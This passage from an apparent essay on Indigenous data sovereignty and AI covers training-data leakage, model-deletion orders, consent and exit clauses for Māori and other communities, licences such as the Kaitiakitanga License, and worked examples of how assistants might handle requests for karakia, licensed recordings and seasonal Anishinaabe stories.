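A module can leak its training data while it is in use. Shi and colleagues prompted a model with the opening words of 10,000 mathematical documents and tried to make it complete them. They recovered 0.7% of the documents with the mathematics module installed, against 0.1% from a model that had not been trained on them. A family would not accept that rate of leakage for a genealogy, though it may be tolerable for textbook exercises. For sensitive data, the researchers recommend a training method that limits how much a module can reveal about any one document.

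The design also needs far more text than most communities have. Each module was trained on 50 billion tokens, which are words or parts of words. Three hundred hour-long tapes, at 10,000 words an hour, contain about three million words. A hapū could perhaps share a module with others, but then it could not withdraw its data without removing theirs too.

A simpler option for a small archive is to keep its data out of training. Animikii, a company run by Jeff Ward of Sandy Bay Ojibway First Nation, stores data for Indigenous organisations on its Niiwin platform. Ward told BetaKit that the platform will let people use a language model to ask questions about their own data, and that the company is looking at models that run entirely offline. If a model looks up the elder's interview each time someone asks about eel weirs, the archive can withdraw the interview by deleting the file. This doesn't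 work for a speech recogniser, which has to train on recordings to learn how people speak.

### Orders to delete, and clauses for leaving

Regulators sometimes require a company to destroy a model. A 2021 settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had developed from users' photographs. A 2022 settlement required the owner of Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, to destroy algorithms derived from data it had collected without parents' permission.

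Deleting a whole model makes it unnecessary to establish what the model remembers, and a company that knows it may lose the model has a strong reason to ask permission first. But if forty communities had contributed to a speech recogniser, an order won by one would take the tool away from the other thirty-nine. Bogen and colleagues think European privacy law probably does not require erasing a whole model when one person requests deletion. A nation would have a better case if its recordings made up most of the data, or if the company had lied to get them. It would still have to persuade the FTC to act, and the order would not affect copies others had already downloaded.

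A contract can give the community its own right to leave. Te Ao Māori News describes the exit right in Taiuru's specification as a response to bias or racism, so it may not cover a hapū that changes its mind or learns that a foreign competitor has bought the company. An exit clause would be more useful if it let the hapū leave for any reason, covered transcripts and models as well as files, and set a date by which the company must stop using the old model.

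The hapū would then need proof. Comparing the old and new models is not enough, because training involves chance, so two models trained on the same data can have different parameters. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore look for the evidence in the training procedure. A contract could require the company to list the files used in each training run and let an auditor chosen by the hapū inspect the list.

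### Keeping the keys

A community that never releases its recordings avoids having to withdraw them later. Erena Mikaere told RNZ that on Te Pā Tūwatawata, where only depositors hold the keys, a hapū or whānau could put extra restrictions on its most sensitive knowledge and keep other material more open. She also hopes iwi will become the "one true source" of their own information, which would give developers a reason to approach them instead of collecting poorer copies elsewhere.

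A hapū that wants to train a speech recogniser on its encrypted tapes has to decrypt them for whoever does the training. If it sends them to a company, the encryption no longer protects that copy. It would keep more control by training the model on computers it manages and keeping it there, as Te Hiku does. This takes money and engineers, and a small hapū might need to share both with its neighbours.

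### Who may revoke consent for a collective?

In the Havasupai case, the tribe sued on its own behalf and for the people who had given blood, using a doctrine that lets a government bring claims for its citizens. A federal court dismissed the claims the tribe made for them. Tilousi and 51 other members sued separately and at one point offered to settle for $10 million, while the tribe asked for $50 million. A company that trained a model on a nation's recordings could likewise receive different demands from the council and the speakers.

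Ward illustrated the difficulty to BetaKit by asking whether the design on moccasins he beads is his own intellectual property or part of something his people own together. A recording also combines individual and collective ownership, since the voice belongs to one woman and the story may belong to her whole hapū.

One workable rule is that the elder and the hapū must both agree before a recording is used, and either can later stop its use. The hapū should not be able to keep the elder's voice in the model against her wishes because the tool is useful. Her earlier signature should not prevent the hapū from withdrawing her account of the weirs if it decides the account was never hers alone to share. The rule should cover only the recordings, because otherwise one speaker could forbid everyone else to build a tool in their own language.

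In the example with 20 shards, a company could remove one speaker's ten recordings by retraining a single shard, if it had kept them together. Removing a hapū's several hundred recordings, scattered through the data, would mean retraining all 20. Companies may therefore find it easier to honour requests from individuals, even where the stronger claim is collective.

The people with authority over the data can also change. A newly elected council might withdraw a permission that the previous one gave, and an elder's children might disagree after her death. The parties could reduce these disputes by agreeing that consent covers only one version of a model. The company would ask again before training the next version, leave out whatever the hapū had withdrawn, and retire the old version on an agreed date. The hapū would have to wait for a withdrawal to take full effect, but the company would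 know what it could rely on until then.

A consent form can help by asking about each use separately. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* reviewed 38 sets of guidelines and found that some vaguely advised researchers to get broad consent for "future research". By contrast, a diabetes study in Darwin, described in *Consent for long-term storage of blood samples by Indigenous Australian research participants*, asked people to answer yes or no to each part of the research, including what should happen to leftover blood. An archive could ask for a yes or no on keeping a tape, training a model on it, releasing that model outside the archive, and using the voice after the speaker's death. It could put the same questions to the hapū and record both sets of answers.

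### What remains when removal is impossible

If thousands of people have downloaded the model, the company can still delete the recordings, stop distributing that version, leave them out of the next one, and tell known users why. It should also admit that copies remain, because a hapū that believes the recordings are gone may not warn the family that a stranger's chatbot could still repeat them.

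Compensation can reach people whom deletion cannot help. The Havasupai settlement paid only 41 individuals, although more than 200 people had given blood. But the university also agreed to help build a health clinic and a high school on the reservation, which could benefit the whole tribe. A company that cannot remove a dialect from its model could pay for the hapū's language classes, or give the hapū free use of the tool and a share of the income. As with the greenstone at Ruatāhuna, the offer would settle the wrong only if the people concerned accepted it.

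A community can also refuse to supply more data. Banishing the university's staff did not undo ten years of research, but it let the Havasupai stop those researchers from collecting more blood. Speech recognisers need new recordings as languages change and users find mistakes, so a developer that hopes to collect more has a practical reason to offer a remedy the community will accept.

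## What the frameworks fix and what they leave to judgment

A developer who hopes to keep a community's cooperation needs to know which of the community's expectations can be written directly into a system's instructions. Some provisions in the frameworks are firm rules, some leave decisions to a named authority, and some are open principles. Communities also withhold certain matters from outsiders, so no published text contains them.

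| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Firm rule | Do not use Te Hiku's speech tools for surveillance. Keep rāhui data out of AI systems (Taiuru). End the lesson if a player tries to force it to start (Brown). |
| Deferral | Māori decide which data are tapu and which are noa (Te Mana Raraunga). Consult the kaitiaki before using tapu data (Taiuru). A community's protocols determine an AI system's place among its relations (the Working Group). |
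| Open principle | Respect the mana of the people the recordings came from (Te Hiku). Do no harm, from the mine onwards (the Working Group). Preserve abundance for future generations (Lewis). |
| Withheld | Whatever the participants on Oʻahu chose to keep among themselves. Tikanga that only a few trained experts hold. Women's ritual material in the Warumungu archive. |

Some of the firm rules depend on decisions the frameworks leave to other people. An engineer can obey the ban on surveillance without asking anyone, but can't keep rāhui tapes out of a training set until a kaitiaki has labelled them.

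The withheld matters make it hard for any system to find the rules by searching. If an assistant finds no published restriction on a chant, the community may have none, or it may have kept the restriction private, like the chant itself. The lack of a published rule is therefore weak evidence of permission.

### Why the writers left room

One reason is that protocols are specific to a place. The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group writes that each community's territory and history have shaped its protocols, and that scholars who merged them flattened Indigenous thought. The OpenCanada article applies similar reasoning to "possession" in OCAP. One First Nation might want to control its own servers, while another might prefer a carefully negotiated contract with a commercial cloud company. A rule requiring every nation to run its own servers would be easy to check,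 but it would override the second nation's decision.

Licences are also meant to change over time and to differ between communities. Te Hiku Media reserves the right to revise its own licence, and its resource page, *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022), links to a practical guide for communities that want to write their own stewardship licences.

Other gaps preserve the authority of knowledge-holders. Auckland Council's *Karakia*, a guidance page on ceremonies, says that blessings take many forms and that the person conducting one may determine the form. That person might be a *tohunga* (ritual expert), a minister or whoever is leading the event. If the council prescribed the words, it would take that choice away.

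Finally, some knowledge is not for publication. Anton Treuer, a professor of Ojibwe, told Benallie, a reporter for the Indigenous news outlet ICT, that people openly share how to snare a rabbit or tap a maple tree. They do not publicly share how to conduct a ceremony, the prayers used in it, or certain legends, because these are sacred.

These reasons don't justify every gap. A useful check is whether the text names someone to fill it. Auckland Council's guidance does, since it leaves the form of a blessing to the person who conducts it. "Do no harm" names nobody to decide how much mining is acceptable, and the published summary of Taiuru's specification leaves unclear whether a kaitiaki can refuse a request. Clearer wording could settle both points without taking a decision away from any community.

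### A karakia to bless a house

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to compose a karakia, a Māori ritual chant or prayer, to bless her house.

A blessing involves actions as well as words. Kāinga Ora's *The impact of blessing new homes for Tairāwhiti whānau* (2024), from New Zealand's public housing agency, describes the work of Morehu, who leads karakia in the Gisborne area and has blessed many of the agency's 90 new homes there. Before anyone moves in, he and others recite karakia and walk through the house, touching the walls and sprinkling water, to cleanse it and give it mauri, or life force. Auckland Council's guidance describes the result as a change from tapu to noa, after which people can use the place without restriction.

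Tom Roa, a professor who recited karakia at the opening of a hospice shop, writes in *Background to a karakia* (2024) that people recite these pre-European chants mainly to acknowledge that they are merely human and that unseen higher powers exist. He adds that, with the help of those powers, the karakia clear a path for people to go about their business safely and with integrity.

The place and the occasion affect who leads a ceremony. According to Kāinga Ora's *Dawn blessing for Te Mātāwai* (2023), Ngāti Whātua Ōrākei blessed a development of 276 homes in central Auckland as the iwi with long-standing occupation of the area. When Wharerangi Marae opened a new meeting house, a group of tohunga began the ceremony and recited karakia, according to the NZ Herald. The Ringatū church, a Māori faith, then held its own service inside.

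Chatbots have been able to produce the words of a karakia for years. In *Māori culture and language observations with ChatGPT*, Taiuru describes asking an early version of ChatGPT for a karakia to Tangaroa, the *atua* (god or ancestral power) of the ocean. It produced 14 lines, seven of them identical. When he asked for one to Rongo, the atua of kūmara (sweet potato), it produced much the same text with the word for "food" in place of the word for "sea". Taiuru called the knowledge behind these attempts rudimentary but found it remarkable that the system could make them at all.

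Newer models would probably write less repetitive verse, but that would not address Te Taka Keegan's objection. In the 1News article *AI chat bots can now write in te reo Māori* (2023), he called the technology "a form of colonisation" because an overseas company was telling Māori how their language should be.

Taiuru's rule against prompting a model for Māori knowledge comes closest to covering the request. If a housing agency adopted the rule, its employees could not make the woman's request on the agency's behalf. But the rule doesn't cover a private householder, and it contains no instruction for an assistant that has already received the request. The Working Group's guidelines would refer the matter to the protocols of a specific community, but the assistant doesn't yet know which community.

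It should therefore begin by asking where the house is, whether the family has ties to an iwi or a church, and what has happened there. The last question matters because people also bless a house after a death, when a cheerful verse about new beginnings would be cruel. The New Zealand Prayer Book, for example, includes an Anglican service for a family returning home after a funeral, *Te Tikanga Karakia mō te Takahi Whare*. Where possible, the minister visits every room, alone or with the mourners.

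With those answers, the assistant could explain what usually happens at a blessing and help the woman write to the local marae or her minister. If she is Anglican, it could also direct her to *The Blessing of a Home*, a published rite in the New Zealand Prayer Book, and tell her which church it comes from. Even this rite limits who may do what, since a minister who takes the service in place of a priest may not celebrate the Eucharist.

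The harder question is whether the assistant should refuse to compose anything. The iwi Ngāti Rangitihi distinguishes newer karakia, which people use as they go about their activities, from traditional ones that honour the atua. The case for declining is strongest for an imitation of a traditional karakia, because the assistant would be inventing an address to the atua, and the family might recite it believing it came from their ancestors. A few plain words of thanks for a new home carry much less risk. The assistant could offer to help the woman write these in English, call them a personal blessing and leave the karakia to someone who can recite it properly. No framework specifies this compromise, so a developer who adopted it should ask Māori advisers whether it is acceptable.

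### Recordings under the Kaitiakitanga License

Suppose a student asks an AI agent to download every te reo recording from a website that displays the Kaitiakitanga License.

If the site belongs to Te Hiku, the agent should not start the download, because the licence requires Te Hiku to approve each request. Being able to play a recording on a public page does not give the listener permission to build a collection.

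However, the name of the licence does not always identify the guardian. Te Hiku's Whare Kōrero app carries programmes from Māori radio stations around the country. According to *He Reo Tuku Iho, He Reo Ora*, each station has total control over what people can access and how, so the agent would have to direct the student to the station that made the recording. The government innovation lab described in Digital.govt.nz's policy uses the same licence for its own cultural content. At the lab, whoever is responsible for developing the content defines what counts as Māori knowledge, in line with tikanga, so the lab would be a better first contact than Te Hiku.

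Taiuru (2021), in *Māori Data Sovereignty Licences*, objects that discussions of data sovereignty have relied on Eurocentric views of Māori society instead of traditional Māori models of ownership. His variants of Te Hiku's licence allow non-commercial copying, so a student could have permission to download recordings under one of them but not under Te Hiku's. An AI agent therefore has to read the licence on the site instead of relying on its name.

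The licence does not determine whether this student will get permission. The agent could help her write a request stating who she is, what she wants to study, where she would store the files, whether she would train a model on them and what she would give back. While she waits, she can still listen to the recordings on the site. Te Hiku insists in its article that data "cannot be kept as a relic in a museum", and it wants people to use its archive appropriately.

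She may wait a long time. Te Hiku warns that it is a small team, cannot respond to every request, and gives priority to Indigenous communities and people who support them in reviving their languages. An agent that runs again the following week must not treat silence as consent. The developer could prevent this with a rule: "If a licence requires permission, do not download the files until the guardian has given it." Te Hiku would still decide whether to grant permission, but the agent would have a clear instruction in the meantime.

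### An Anishinaabe winter story

Suppose someone in Minneapolis asks a chatbot in July for a sacred story of the Anishinaabe, a group of peoples that includes the Ojibwe.

MPR News' *Snow on the ground means time for Native American storytelling* (2025) explains that, by tradition, snow must be on the ground before anyone tells sacred Ojibwe stories. Treuer adds two more signs: the bears are asleep and the birds have migrated.

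People give several reasons for waiting:

- Telling the most sacred stories in summer disrupts the balance of things, because all of creation stops to listen, according to the University of Waterloo's *Anishinaabe storytelling in the wintertime* (2024).
- An underwater *manito*, or spirit, hibernates in winter and will not hear the stories then, in the account given in Koognaasewin's *Winter Customs & Practices*.
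- People were busy in summer. This is the explanation that Staples, in *Winter Legends Start with Snowfall*, thinks likely. As a child, he also heard that anyone who told a legend out of season would end up with a frog in their bed.

The chatbot does not have to choose among these reasons, because they all support the same answer in July.

None of the AI frameworks described so far includes a rule about when to tell these stories. The closest is the Working Group's guideline on data sovereignty, which leaves communities to decide when to share their knowledge. The rule about snow comes from Anishinaabe custom, so a developer who read only documents about AI would miss it.

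In July the chatbot should wait. It can explain why many Ojibwe storytellers do the same, offer to look for a public storytelling event once snow has fallen, and suggest something people share all year, such as how to tap a maple tree.

When the same person asks again in January, with snow outside, the season is right but other conditions remain. Treuer says most of the elders he has worked with do not trust everyone else to use the stories only in winter, so they ask a listener to bring tobacco and "turn off the recorder" before they begin. A chatbot cannot receive tobacco, and the company that runs it often stores the conversation, which is like leaving the recorder on. A chatbot that generated its own version of the story would also bypass the elder's choice of listener.

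Some winter stories can still be shared openly under these conditions. The Independent's *Only-in-winter stories pass on Ojibwe spiritual teachings* describes storytelling at a school in late February, and Treuer compares the legends to Aesop's fables, which are fun for children but have deeper messages. In winter, a chatbot could refer the user to a version that a named Anishinaabe storyteller has chosen to make public. This keeps the story connected to the storyteller, who can decide whether to leave it online.

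A user in Sydney would raise a further problem, because July is winter there, but there is no snow and the bears in Minnesota are awake. If the user is Anishinaabe, the chatbot could ask what her family does. Otherwise it could wait for winter in Anishinaabe country, since the custom developed around the animals and weather there.

### The burden of consultation

A company might object that a system with millions of users cannot consult a knowledge-holder before each reply. Even if it could, it would overwhelm the few people able to answer. Suppose a million people a year ask a chatbot about Māori ritual, and it refers 1% of them to a pūkenga. That makes 10,000 enquiries a year, or about 27 a day, for people who also have funerals to attend and students to teach. Te Hiku Media already receives more requests than it can answer.

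But the systems in these three examples can respond without consulting anybody first. The assistant asks the woman about her house, the agent leaves the recordings where they are, and the chatbot waits for snow. Because referring someone, waiting and declining are definite actions, a developer can write them into instructions and a tester can check whether the system follows them.

The reply deals well with the system's need for an immediate answer but less well with the knowledge-holders' workload, because each referral may add to it. A well-designed assistant can reduce that workload by explaining what is already public, so that people contact knowledge-holders only when they need a decision. Instead of giving out an elder's name, it can refer people to organisations that have agreed to take enquiries. Developers can also consult once about a whole class of requests. For example, a company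 could pay pūkenga to agree on which published karakia its assistant may recommend, and meet them again each year to review the list.

Some businesses have begun to offer such help. RNZ (2025) interviewed Atarau Hamilton, the founder of MahiAI, a Hawke's Bay company that checks whether other companies' AI-generated content accords with tikanga. Hamilton started it after noticing that systems such as ChatGPT produced false or generic material about Māori. The companies that generate the content pay for the service. However, approval from MahiAI is not consent from a particular hapū, so the service suits a general article about Māori New Year better than a recording that a hapū regards as tapu.

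### When referring or declining fails

In urgent cases, a referral may come too late. The Anglican service for a house after a death takes place as soon as possible after the funeral. Suppose a family returns home that evening, far from their marae, and the minister doesn't answer the phone. If the assistant only tells them to consult a knowledge-holder, they may have to enter the house with nothing to say. It would be kinder to give them the published prayers, explain that they are Anglican, and help them find someone who can come the next day. The family might later learn that their own people would have done it differently. The frameworks offer no way to weigh that risk against the harm of leaving them without help.

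A referral also requires knowing whom to ask. A man whose grandmother was adopted may know only that she came from Waikato, and the Waikato confederation has 33 iwi and hapū, according to Clark and colleagues. The assistant can help him search adoption and land records, but it cannot tell him whose custom to follow until he finds her hapū. If a recording is unlabelled and the singer unidentified, waiting for permission could mean waiting forever. Keeping the recording out of a training set still makes sense, since the family may appear later and removing it from a trained model would be difficult. But refusing to let anyone hear it could prevent the family from ever recognising the voice.

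Authorities may also disagree. A storyteller on the website Zhaawan Art publishes sacred stories online and believes the ban on telling them in the warm months is fairly recent. The storyteller argues that people once thought the spirits listened on winter nights and even joined in the telling, which conflicts with the belief that the spirits sleep in winter. This conflict does not show when either belief arose, and a recent rule could still bind the people who accept it. Even so, the storyteller shares the stories, while other Ojibwe teachers would want a chatbot to wait until winter.

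The chatbot goes against those teachers if it links to the site in July, and against the storyteller if it declines. Waiting is usually safer, because the user can still hear the story later, while hearing it too early can't be undone. But a system that always waits will always side with the strictest authority, and if millions of people learn about the custom from it, they may never discover that anyone disagrees.

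Kukutai describes a set of digital labels for research data on plants, animals and other living things. One of them, "Multiple communities", is for information in which several communities have rights. A developer who sees this label can tell not to rely on permission from only one community, but the label does not settle what to do if one agrees and another refuses.

A chatbot could describe both positions on the winter stories and name the people who hold them, but still wait until it snows to tell the story itself. Communities have more options. The marae at Wharerangi had a history with the Ringatū church and wanted it to take part, so the church held its service after the tohunga had completed the traditional ceremony.
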